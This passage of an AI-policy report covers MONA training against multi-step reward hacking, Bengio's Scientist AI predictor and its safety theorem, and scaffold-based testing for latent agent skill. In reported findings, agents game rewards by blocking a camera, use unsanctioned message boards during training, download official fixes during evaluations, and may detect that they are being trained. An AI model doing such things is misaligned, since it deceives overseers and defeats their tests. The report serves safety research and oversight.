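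Filan pressed Lindner on the risky middle of this range, where an overseer can foresee a plan's good result but not the bad means of reaching it. An overseer who doesn't know that the plan leads to a high reward won't approve it for that reason, and one who understands the whole plan will reject it. Lindner thought the middle case unlikely when a person thinks the plan through, but he agreed that a prediction market could fail in this way. He said the team had no general solution for designing approval.

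In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), independent researcher Nathan Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one. He first confirmed the original contrast from Google DeepMind's published results, without repeating the training. Agents given ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while agents trained with MONA blocked it in 0.0% and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then trained two simple classifiers to estimate whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behaviour, and used the difference between their estimates as the approval score.

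The agent also never cheated under Heath's best learned overseer, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he ran most configurations just once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result shows that a weak overseer can leave an agent incompetent, but not whether longer training would have produced competence or cheating.

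### The training horizon

A developer can train an agent to optimize over several steps, rather than only one step or the whole job. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version of MONA that counts real rewards for the next M steps and then adds an approval score. This cuts off later rewards completely, whereas ordinary discounting only shrinks them. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away still counts for about 0.5% of its value, which can matter if the reward is large.

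In Camera Dropbox, a longer horizon usually made the agent better at the task and more likely to cheat. When the researchers changed the game so that blocking the camera took more boxes, cheating appeared only at longer horizons. A real developer will not know how many steps the shortest harmful strategy takes, so they will have to guess low.

A shorter horizon also doesn't always make an agent weaker. In a small decision problem from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take the best path and scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

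### What MONA does and does not withhold

MONA limits which plans a model learns, but the model can still become highly capable of carrying out long ones. If an overseer scores every step of a week-long project well, the model learns to complete week-long projects in ways the overseer understands. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy when approval scores are ideal, and that it does at least as well as an expert when the scores are based on that expert's expected results. A company could therefore use MONA throughout and still produce a strong agent.

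For a reasoning model, a whole chain of thought counts as one step, because nothing outside the model responds until the chain is finished. MONA therefore allows ordinary training on proofs. It also does not prevent cheating within a single answer, such as writing a program that hard-codes the results its tests expect.

MONA gives up strategies that work but that no overseer would have endorsed in advance. The paper's example is a 2016 move by Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. Filan doubted the example because strong players who saw the move took it seriously at once. He proposed training a Go program with approval scores from a model of a good amateur and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and he expects MONA to allow performance well beyond the overseer's own, because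 judging a research proposal is much easier than thinking of one.

In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training then-current systems with MONA, arguing that developers could still detect and correct cheating. OpenAI's agents used unsanctioned message boards during training in 2026, which weakens that assumption.

### Withholding tools during training

The simplest way to avoid teaching tool use is to train without tools. This hurts performance on work that requires a model to keep exact track of something over many steps. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, measured the loss on puzzles that require a model to rearrange a row of items into a target order by swapping neighbours, where one wrong swap makes the answer wrong.

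OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles that needed 10 swaps, 34% of those that needed 30, and fewer than 10% of those that needed more than 50. The twelve models tested fell below 50% accuracy at between 19 and 31 steps. On puzzles that needed more than 20 steps, the models scored 17–42% by reasoning alone and 76–94% when they could call an exact solver.

The researchers explain the decline by assuming that the chance of a mistake grows along the chain. For GPT-4o they put it at 0.02 + 0.001d at step d, so the chance of getting through d steps without a mistake is about

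exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

which is 78% at 10 steps, 51% at 22 and 35% at 30. With a constant 2% chance of error, the model would still get through 30 steps 55% of the time. Because they fitted the formula to these same scores, the close match does not confirm their explanation, which is that the model gradually loses its hold on earlier steps as the text gets longer. The change they measured directly in how models spread their attention over earlier text accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error.

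Guo and colleagues also argue that the limit comes from the models' design, so more training cannot remove it. Their main evidence is that fine-tuning on 5,000 perfect solutions raised accuracy by just 0.9 percentage points. They tested this on only one model, with 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't settle the question for larger ones. The small reasoning model o3-mini kept its accuracy above 50% for longer than the larger o3, which is some evidence against a design limit. The researchers attribute the difference to how o3-mini reasons.

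The result applies to tasks such as tracing a program's variables or combining several database tables. Guo and colleagues don't predict the same for open-ended writing, approximate reasoning or problems with only a few exact steps. The gap also overstates the value of tools, because the solver could solve the whole puzzle in under a tenth of a second. But a developer who trained a model without any tools would make it worse at the analytical work the policy is meant to encourage.

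Training without tools also gives weak protection. A scaffold can store files and run programs to keep the exact record that the model loses, so the weakness would shrink once someone gave the model a computer. The better compromise is to train with tools that only calculate, such as a solver or a proof checker. The model needs some practice with these, since even with the solver it failed on 6–24% of puzzles, mostly because of errors in passing information to and from the tool. That practice will also teach the model to format commands correctly, which was one of R1's weaknesses as an agent.

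### Removing agent skill afterwards

A developer who already has a capable agent might try to remove the skill, for example with further training that rewards the model for stopping after a few actions and handing the job back to a person. This takes few resources, but it mostly changes what the model tends to do, and the model may keep the skill.

The other method is to train a new model on the old model's answers to self-contained problems, leaving out all of its transcripts. The new model would never have trained on long tasks, though the old model's habits could still carry over through its answers. This requires another training run, and the new model would probably reason somewhat less well than the old one.

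The closest experimental evidence is the Camera Dropbox network that stopped cheating after MONA training. It shows that changing incentives can replace a learned strategy in a small network. A tester would also need to know whether the retrained network could relearn the old strategy faster than a new network could learn it. For language models, light fine-tuning may restore a removed skill, so a developer should treat removal as a supplement to the earlier measures. Removal could also damage reasoning, because both proofs and projects require planning and error-checking.

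### A sample training specification

The following specification is for a company that wants a model with strong reasoning but weak agent skill. The numerical limits are starting points that the company should revise after testing.

| Stage | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Add no agent transcripts and filter out published ones. Plant 1,000 known transcripts before filtering and report how many the filter misses. | Weak evidence from Yandex that transcripts build agent skill; conjecture that filtering them out keeps it weak |
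| Reinforcement learning problems | Use complete problem statements, one reply and a checker that sees only the reply. Limit programs to 500 lines. | Evidence from R1; conjecture for much stronger reasoners and for the length limit |
| Tools | Allow solvers, calculators and proof checkers. Allow no network access. | Evidence from Guo and colleagues that exact tools greatly improve long calculations; conjecture that practice with them adds little agent skill |
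| Length of attempts | Allow at most five tool calls. Delete all files afterwards and never start from another attempt's results. | Conjecture |
| Credit | Let the final score reward the calls within one attempt and nothing later. For any longer attempt, use MONA with overseers who do not see the outcome. | Evidence from MONA's two-step and grid experiments that this reduces multi-step cheating; no evidence that it weakens agent skill |
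| Removal | Use only as a supplement, and repeat all reasoning and agent tests afterwards. | Conjecture |
| Checks during training | Measure the time horizon after every fourfold increase in reasoning training. Pause if it has doubled. | Conjecture about the threshold |

The limit of five calls lets a model set up a calculation, correct a formatting mistake and check the answer, but it is too low for most software repairs. If the company finds that reasoning suffers, it should raise this limit before relaxing the ban on network access, because a few more calls to a solver can't affect anything outside the company's computers.

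The last row matters most if the company keeps expanding its reasoning training. If the time horizon keeps doubling when the company has added only harder proofs, tightening the other rules would not help much, and the company would have to choose between slowing its reasoning training and accepting a stronger agent.

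## The Scientist AI design: a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Each rule in that specification is meant to keep one skill out of an ordinary language model. Scientist AI, the design that Bengio's organisation LawZero is developing, changes what the model learns to do. Its central component is a predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. Bengio and colleagues, whose 2026 paper gives the fullest account of the design, call the predictor disinterested because its training gives it no stake in the outcomes of its answers.

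The design restricts the predictor's dispositions but not its skills. A good enough predictor could identify the better of two plans for running a laboratory, but nothing in its training would push it towards running the laboratory. A developer who wants a weak agent therefore has to find out both whether the predictor has no goals and how much skill as an agent someone else could draw out of it.

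### One question from source to answer

A doctor asks whether a new drug, K, lowers blood pressure in people over 60. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Before training, a program rewrites the sources. A press release claiming that the drug K works becomes the record "The company stated in March 2026 that K lowers blood pressure". Bengio and colleagues call this a communication act. The record is true even if the drug is useless, because the company did make the claim. Only direct measurements (such as a blood pressure reading from a trial), the outputs of programs and proven theorems enter the data as plain facts. Everything else becomes a communication act by default, including the theories in scientific papers. The program also converts text that is neither true nor false, so "Hello!" becomes a statement that a certain person said hello.

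An ordinary language model learns to write more press releases. The predictor has to explain why the company issued this one. The drug may work, or the company may just want to sell it. The right way to weigh such explanations is Bayes' rule, and the predictor Q learns to approximate the result:

Q(y | x) ≈ Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and Dₙ is the set of n rewritten records. P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before taking the data into account, and Pₙ is the posterior, the probabilities after doing so.

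Suppose the prior probability that K works is 20%, or odds of 0.25. The company would issue its press release with 90% probability if K worked and 60% if it didn't, so the release multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 0.375, which raises the probability to only 27%. The trial readings are eight times as likely if K works, which raises the odds to 3 and the probability to 75%.

Nobody can do this calculation exactly for every statement people might make. The network can answer immediately, perhaps with 60%. It can also work with a second learned component called the Explainer, which proposes relevant hidden statements, such as "The trial's two groups were equally healthy at the start". The predictor gives this statement an 80% chance of being true. It gives K an 85% chance of working if the groups were equal and 35% if they weren't, which averages to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 75%. In practice the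 system samples several sets of hidden statements and averages the results. It can also show these statements to the doctor, who then knows that the answer depends heavily on how the trial chose its groups.

Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the hidden statements. This trains the predictor to judge whether claims are true in fields where nearly all the text is opinion.

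A scaffold then decides whether to release the answer. It uses the predictor as a guardrail by asking how likely a harmful event H is if the system releases the answer q, and how likely it is if the system withholds it:

Δ = logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold)

The logit of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), and c is the context of the request. A negative difference counts as zero. If Δ reaches a threshold α, the system returns "no prediction". The developers choose H and α in advance. Suppose H is a serious injury from K and α is 0.5. If releasing the 75% figure raises the chance of an injury from 0.10% to 0.12%, Δ is 0.18 and the doctor gets the answer. If someone asks which dose of K would kill a patient without showing up in a blood test, an answer might raise the chance from 0.1% to 1%. Δ would then be 2.3, so the system would withhold the answer.

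Publishing a prediction can change the outcome it predicts. If the system publishes a 5% chance that a bank will fail this month, depositors may stay calm and the chance may really be 5%. If it publishes 90%, they may rush to withdraw their money and make 90% correct. Bengio and colleagues require that the predictor still give the same number after accounting for that number's release. Both numbers pass this test, so the scaffold chooses between them by an explicit rule that an auditor can read, such as preferring the number with less predicted harm.

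### Consequence invariance

A training process is consequence-invariant if it never selects a model based on the real-world effects of its outputs, whether observed or predicted. The predictor still learns to forecast effects, so training can penalise it for misjudging the chance of a bank run, but not for causing one. The rule covers the training objective, the parameter updates and the choice among saved versions of the model.

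The table applies the rule to common training methods. The entries on MONA and self-contained problems extend the paper's reasoning to methods it does not analyse.

| Training method | Does it satisfy the rule? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word of existing text | Yes | Nothing the model writes affects the text it learns from |
| Rewarding answers that human raters prefer | No | The reward depends on the answer's effect on a person |
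| Rewarding an agent for completing a task | No | The reward depends on what the agent's actions brought about |
| Scoring each action by an overseer's forecast of its usefulness, as MONA does | No | Predicted effects count too |
| Rewarding correct answers to self-contained problems | Probably | The score depends only on the text of the answer |
| Keeping the version that makes the fewest errors after release | No | A model can reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict |
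| Training a later model on records of what happened after release | Yes | The records are ordinary observations in a new, fixed dataset |

Next-word prediction satisfies consequence invariance, so the rule does not remove goals that a model picks up by imitation. Scientist AI relies on the rewritten sources to remove them.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically. Let σ be any rearrangement of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ, so swapping which future a predictor favours never changes its score.

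Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step. A published forecast of 70% for "up" makes the number go up 70% of the time. A predictor that steered the number towards +10 would have to favour "up" at both −4 and +4. But swapping up and down everywhere produces a mirror image of this world, and an invariant predictor has to give mirror-image answers. If it gives "up" 70% at −4, it must give "up" 30% at +4, so it can't steer towards +10 from both places. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries in the situation, and they do not analyse how many symmetries real situations have.

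They also require only that the training process be invariant, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors. They acknowledge that this invariance is hard to test from a model's behaviour, so an auditor would again need the company's records, including the rule for choosing among saved versions.

### What the theorem bounds

Even if training never rewards a dangerous predictor, it might produce one by accident. A training run depends on random choices, such as the network's starting parameters, so it could end in many different predictors. The paper's main safety result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that it ends in a dangerous one:

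νₜ(𝒜) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that, after t steps of training, the predictor belongs to 𝒜, the set of dangerous predictors. A predictor is dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its answers raise the log-odds of the harmful event H, relative to a system that never answers, by more than a chosen limit, A_safe.

A predictor's loss measures how far its answers are from the posterior. If we sort all the predictors that could exist at the start of training into narrow bands by loss, R_shell is the highest proportion of dangerous predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that proportion in any band.

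The proof is short. The probability of a dangerous predictor is an average of the dangerous fractions in the bands, weighted by how likely training is to be in each band. No fraction can exceed C_bad × R_shell, so the average can't either. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

### A made-up count

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because causing serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In an invented example, a predictor answers 100 questions about harm, and its loss is the number it gets wrong. Each wrong answer is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the harm. A harmful plan gets past the guardrail only if the predictor underestimates the harm on five particular questions.

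Consider the predictors with exactly ten wrong answers. The chance that those ten include the five critical questions is

(10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96)

or about 3.3 in a million. All five must also be underestimates, which has a chance of 1 in 32. About one predictor in 9.6 million in this band is therefore dangerous. If training made dangerous predictors a thousand times as common, they would still be only about one in 9,600.

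However, the theorem uses the worst band. Among predictors that get all 100 questions wrong, one in 32 is dangerous, so R_shell is 1/32. With C_bad at 1,000, the bound is about 31, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. An appendix to the paper gives a sharper bound that weights each band by the chance that training is in it, so the worst band adds little to the bound for a well-trained predictor. The dangerous fraction of the worst band also shrinks when a plan needs more errors. If a plan needed 20 particular underestimates, only one in a million predictors in that band would be dangerous.

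The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might take 100 misjudged conversation turns with each. If a predictor made each error independently with a probability of 1%, the probability of it making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues present the 1% as illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence.

How convincing the argument is depends heavily on this independence, and neural networks tend to make related mistakes together. In the invented case, a single error, such as treating K as harmless to the kidneys, might cause all five underestimates. If one predictor in a thousand made that error, the dangerous fraction would be at least one in a thousand instead of one in 9.6 million. The theorem would count these predictors as dangerous because it defines danger by the harm, not by the cause of the errors. According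 to the appendix, the bound weakens when harmful errors line up with the ways predictors most easily vary. How often this happens in large networks is an empirical question.

### Assumptions that carry the weight

Four assumptions support the safety case:

1. Training does not greatly increase the share of dangerous predictors within any band. Bengio and colleagues argue for this from consequence invariance, because training then has no signal pointing towards harm. The theorem itself requires only that C_bad be finite, so a useful bound needs a separate argument that it is small.
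2. Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss. The authors give a structural argument but have not established this for any specific scenario.
3. The posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail. Many releases that each pass can add up to a large risk. If fifty releases each raised the log-odds of an injury by 0.18 and the increases simply added, the chance would go from 0.1% to about 89%, though every release was below the threshold of 0.5.
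4. Nobody has chosen the prior or the data to steer the outcome.

A developer who doubts the first two assumptions can rely on a weaker result. With enough computation, the predictor should approach the posterior, and safety then depends mainly on the third assumption. But this result doesn't cover predictors whose training stopped early, and in practice all training stops early.

Researchers could test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare by training many small predictors, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would show that R_shell is large, but finding none would be weak evidence that it is small, because the search could have missed them.

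### Limits on the guarantee

The largest missing piece is a program to rewrite the sources. Bengio and colleagues state what the program must achieve but give no completed algorithm. It would have to distinguish measurements from reports of measurements across most of the internet. For example, a table of blood pressure readings is a record of measurements to the people who took them, but a claim to everyone else. If the program treats the table as fact, the predictor has to accept the data from a fraudulent trial as true and cannot explain them as fraud. Treating every table as a claim would leave the predictor very few facts on which to base its predictions.

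The guarantee covers only goals that arise inside the predictor. It doesn't cover people misusing honest answers, uncoordinated mistakes from too little data or computation, interactions between several predictors, or inputs written to mislead the system. The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false for a doctor with a patient in an emergency. Developers have to specify the harmful event, so a guardrail that checks only for injuries from K would not stop an answer that helped someone rob a pharmacy.

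The guarantee does not stop anyone from using the predictor inside an agent, which is its most important limitation for a policy of withholding autonomy. In an April 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio suggested using the predictor to choose actions, by estimating how likely each one is to meet a user's goal and a safety goal. He said he was working on an agentic version of Scientist AI with the same kind of guarantees, though he had talked little about it publicly.

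The design would not limit the time horizon of an agent built on the predictor. If the predictor were accurate about the consequences of actions, the agent could choose well at step 400 of a project without any agent-specific training. Developers who wanted to withhold long-horizon autonomy would still have to test the predictor inside strong scaffolds and control who could query it.

### Objections from outside

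In the same interview, Wiblin said critics think the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper. They also worry that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so fast and are so expensive to match. Wiblin himself doubted Bengio's suggestion that a system trained to model the truth might be more capable than today's models, because if it were, companies would presumably be investing in it.

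Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that companies in fierce competition focus on small changes to a method that already works. That explains why companies might neglect a good idea, but it isn't evidence that his idea is good. He responded to the concern about lateness by arguing that the stakes justify trying an approach even without a guarantee that it will work. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might gain most from betting on a different method, and Bengio found this plausible.

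The cost objection is harder to answer. Bengio expects that a developer could keep almost all the data and techniques behind current models. But a company that followed the paper strictly would have to pay for a complete new training run, because an existing pretrained model would already have learned to imitate. The paper suggests a cheaper experiment, which is to train an existing model further on rewritten data and compare its honesty and reasoning with the original's.

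When LawZero (2026) announced the paper, it claimed that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety, which is a stronger claim than the paper supports. The paper's accuracy claims hold in the limit of enough data and computation, and they depend on informal assumptions about how the predictor will interpret language. The guardrail also withholds some true answers, which makes the system less useful even when the predictor is accurate.

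### Competing with systems that run experiments

A predictor that only answers questions might fall behind a system that runs its own experiments. Biomedical experiments, unlike checks of a proof, are slow, expensive and only partly informative. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) argues that AI systems will therefore have to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. The paper does not discuss Scientist AI.

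Bengio and colleagues answer this objection in their third appendix by saying that people or the scaffold can run searches, simulations and other tools, and that the results reach the predictor as new information after the rewriting step. If a learned component chooses the tools, its choices must be scored on whether they make the predictions more accurate, not on their effects in the world.

The scaffold could choose experiments by a simple formula. Suppose two explanations of a disease are equally likely. One experiment would point to the correct explanation 90% of the time and another 60% of the time. The first would provide an expected 0.53 bits of information and the second 0.03 bits, so if they cost the same, the code picks the first. The predictor only has to supply the 90% and the 60%.

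This answers part of the objection. The predictor can use the results of experiments immediately, and a later version can train on them as ordinary records. But no version can be rewarded for proposing a useful experiment, because that would select it by its effects. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not cover training the predictor on its own interactions with the world. An agent trained this way might learn to propose one good experiment directly, while the scaffold would have to score thousands of candidates.

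The disadvantage is probably smallest where results are easy to check. It could be large in a laboratory, where much of a researcher's skill is judging which line of work will still look promising in three months. However, Zitnik also has scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI reviews the hypotheses and links each result to the hypothesis behind it. A predictor with a careful scaffold could do the AI's part. No one has yet compared the two kinds of system on the same research problem.

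### What LawZero has built

LawZero started in June 2025 with $30 million and a team of more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). By April 2026, philanthropic funding totaled about $35 million, according to Wiblin. *How to keep AI in check?*, an article in the Canadian magazine Be Giant, gives $40 million at launch without naming the currency. That would be close to the $30 million figure if the amount is in Canadian dollars.

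LawZero had grown to roughly 40 staff by July 2026 and hoped to reach 100 within a year, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). LawZero was also seeking money from the Canadian government, partly to pay for computing. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI, but did not disclose the amount.

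These sums are far too small to build a model that could compete with those of the leading companies. Wiblin's summary of the interview puts the cost of a frontier-scale version in the billions of dollars. LawZero plans to demonstrate the method on open models and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a larger version. The model's size matters even if LawZero sells only its first intended product, a guardrail for other companies' agents. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

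LawZero has published theory but no results from a trained Scientist AI. The experiments listed on LawZero's *Research* page tested existing open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers altered a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence that was. The models identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Since developers sometimes make similar alterations during training, a model might use them to detect that it is being trained. This is a reason to want a predictor whose honesty doesn't depend on whether anyone is testing it, but it isn't evidence that LawZero can build one. Be Giant reported in November 2026 that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

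## Testing for latent agency with scaffolds and light fine-tuning

A company that trains a Scientist AI, or an ordinary reasoning model under rules like those in the sample specification, still has to show that nobody else can cheaply turn the model into a strong agent. A short time horizon in the company's own scaffold is weak evidence of this, because latent agency might not show up there. The reliability of a test for latent agency depends on elicitation, which is the effort to get the best performance out of a model.

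METR had to deal with this as soon as reasoning models appeared, and in 2024 it built a scaffold called Triframe for OpenAI's o1-preview. METR's simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a plain loop, while Triframe adds deliberation before every action. One model call suggests a strategy, several propose actions, and others compare the proposals so that only the best-rated action goes ahead. In a February 2026 note, METR described Triframe as suited to reasoning models in general, but its preliminary measurements favoured Triframe for GPT-5 and ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5. Testing with only one scaffold would therefore have underrated one of those models.

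### How the test works

The tester keeps the model fixed, varies the scaffold, and then allows a little fine-tuning:

1. Run the model several times in a plain loop such as ReAct, changing nothing between runs. The spread shows how much the results vary by chance.
2. Run the model on the same tasks in several other scaffolds, including one that someone has tuned for this model.
3. Fine-tune copies of the model on small sets of agent transcripts, for example 100 and 1,000, and run the copies in the plain loop.
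4. Run the fine-tuned copies in the best scaffold from step 2.

Step 4 is necessary because the gains from a scaffold and from fine-tuning may not simply add up. A model that formats its commands badly, as R1 did, may gain little from a good scaffold until fine-tuning fixes the formatting.

Each run should produce a time horizon on agent tasks, so the tester can compare it directly with the limit the developer promised. The tester also has to cut the agents off from the internet. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, discarded their early runs because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts.

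### Large scaffold effects

The largest well-documented gap comes from GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold was ReAct, another divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress, and the third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools.

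On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, a gap of 28 points. But the ReAct scaffold had a web browser, while the others had a search tool and a text editor, so the gap reflects the tools as well as the structure. Many runs also failed because of a fault in Anthropic's service. The 28-point gap excludes those runs, and counting them as wrong answers reduces it to 14 points. Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that forces a model to plan may partly make up for the missing reasoning, so the gap could be smaller for a model that reasons at length.

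Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The three Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions, with gaps of 25 points for the weakest, 13 for the middle one and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, their gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a gap of 17 points on the harder questions, and GPT-5.5 had a gap of only 6.

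An older case comes from the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified. In their survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) list scores that range, depending on the scaffold, from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 52.8% to 63.7% for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They warn that the entries do not all use the same version of each model. The 33.6% score belongs to the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the 20-point gap may come from the difference in model version.

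Gundlach, Brown and colleagues compared cost and accuracy using a public leaderboard that runs 18 models on several agent benchmarks, usually once in a general scaffold and once in a scaffold built for the benchmark. In some cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They equate this with about two years of progress in models, because the price of a given level of performance typically falls tenfold a year. After controlling for price and benchmark, they also found that the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model.

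Their comparison depends on its baseline, a general scaffold that makes the model write Python code for every action. They note that many of the other scaffolds would have looked far better against a baseline without tools. Some of the specialised scaffolds may also suit only the benchmark they were made for. On GAIA, the same switch of scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate but made others worse.

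### Small scaffold effects

METR tested whether its simple scaffolds were limiting models' performance by comparing them with commercial ones, running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would produce, and Codex beat its Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Quadrupling the tokens Opus 4.5 could use in Claude Code barely changed its time horizon. METR points out that companies built these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its own tasks run without anyone watching. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering further help, even though no user was present.

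*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a study on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two Chinese models built for agent work. It ran both in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Switching scaffolds changed a given model's score by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Swapping the model changed the score by 4 to 10 points. The scaffolds differed far more in token use, with one using about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another.

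An 8-point gap on 50 tasks is four tasks, and two runs of the same system can easily differ by that much. Liu and Han therefore compared the effect of changing scaffolds with the variation between reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

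Two of their pairings did show real differences. OpenCode trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, probably because it did not continue replies that had hit the length limit. With a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks, it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points.

Other coding benchmarks fall in between. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that three models' scores varied by 0.9, 1.7 and 7.5 points across three scaffolds. On *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests repeated changes to websites, switching scaffolds changed a model's average score by about 8 to 10.5 points.

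### Why the results differ

Scaffolds matter more for some tasks than for others. To repair software, a model needs to read files, edit them and run tests, and it can do all of this from a command line. A GAIA question may require finding a page, reading a spreadsheet and combining the two, so the choice of tools and the order of the steps matter more. Scaffolds also make less difference when a model has little room to improve. The two models with the smallest spreads on *SWE-Bench Pro V2* solved 95–98% of the tasks in every scaffold.

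The gap also depends on how bad the worst scaffold is. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. METR looked for such faults by reading transcripts of tasks on which a commercial scaffold did much worse than METR's own scaffold. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks.

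The amount of agent training a model has had matters most for the policy. By 2026, developers had trained most leading models to plan, keep notes and recover from errors, so a scaffold that enforces these habits adds little. *Satori-SWE* (2025) collects scores from a time when models had much less of this training. GPT-4o solved 23.0% of SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model chooses each step. It solved 38.8% with Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the fault, writing repairs and choosing among them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% with SWE-agent and 50.8% with Agentless.

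R1, a reasoning model whose time horizon METR measured at 35 minutes, scored 49.2% with Agentless, almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So a reasoner with little practice as an agent could repair software nearly as well as one of the best agents of its day, provided that ordinary code chose each step. Agentless works only for this kind of job, where the order of the steps is known in advance, unlike in a month-long project.

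Agent training does not always make a model less sensitive to its scaffold. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold lose up to 29 points in another, while base models vary much less. Starace also found the largest gap in Opus 4.7, which has had plenty of agent training. The evidence is mixed, so a cautious tester should allow for the possibility that a deliberately weak agent could gain as much from scaffolds as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. METR's reassuring result for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 may not apply to such an agent.

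### Does a scaffold reveal ability or add it?

If scaffolds only bring out what a model can already do, enough testing should find the limit, but if they add ability, a new scaffold could always take the model further. Two papers from October 2026 take different approaches to the question of whether scaffolds reveal ability or add it.

In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave each system up to 128 attempts at every task. A model that succeeds on 5% of its attempts has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.95^64) of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. A scaffold that raises the 5% to 50% greatly improves the model's score on a single attempt, but the model could already solve the task without it. The researchers therefore compared scaffolds on the share of tasks solved at least once. They had Claude Opus 5 improve each scaffold over repeated rounds while the smaller model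 inside it stayed the same.

On a test of predicting the criminal charges in a legal case, the improved scaffold raised the single-attempt score of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, by 25 points. The gain shrank to 3 points when a case counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. By that measure, the original scaffold solved 53 of the 100 cases, and the improved one solved 49 of those plus 7 others. Most of the single-attempt gain therefore came from more reliably solving cases the model could already solve with the original scaffold.

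Improved scaffolds led to some new successes on information-search questions. One question asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question in its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for the name it had just discovered, found the page 125 times and gave the correct answer 122 times. Still, the best improved scaffold solved 73% of the hardest search questions at least once, compared with 71% for the original scaffold and 78% for a model four times as large.

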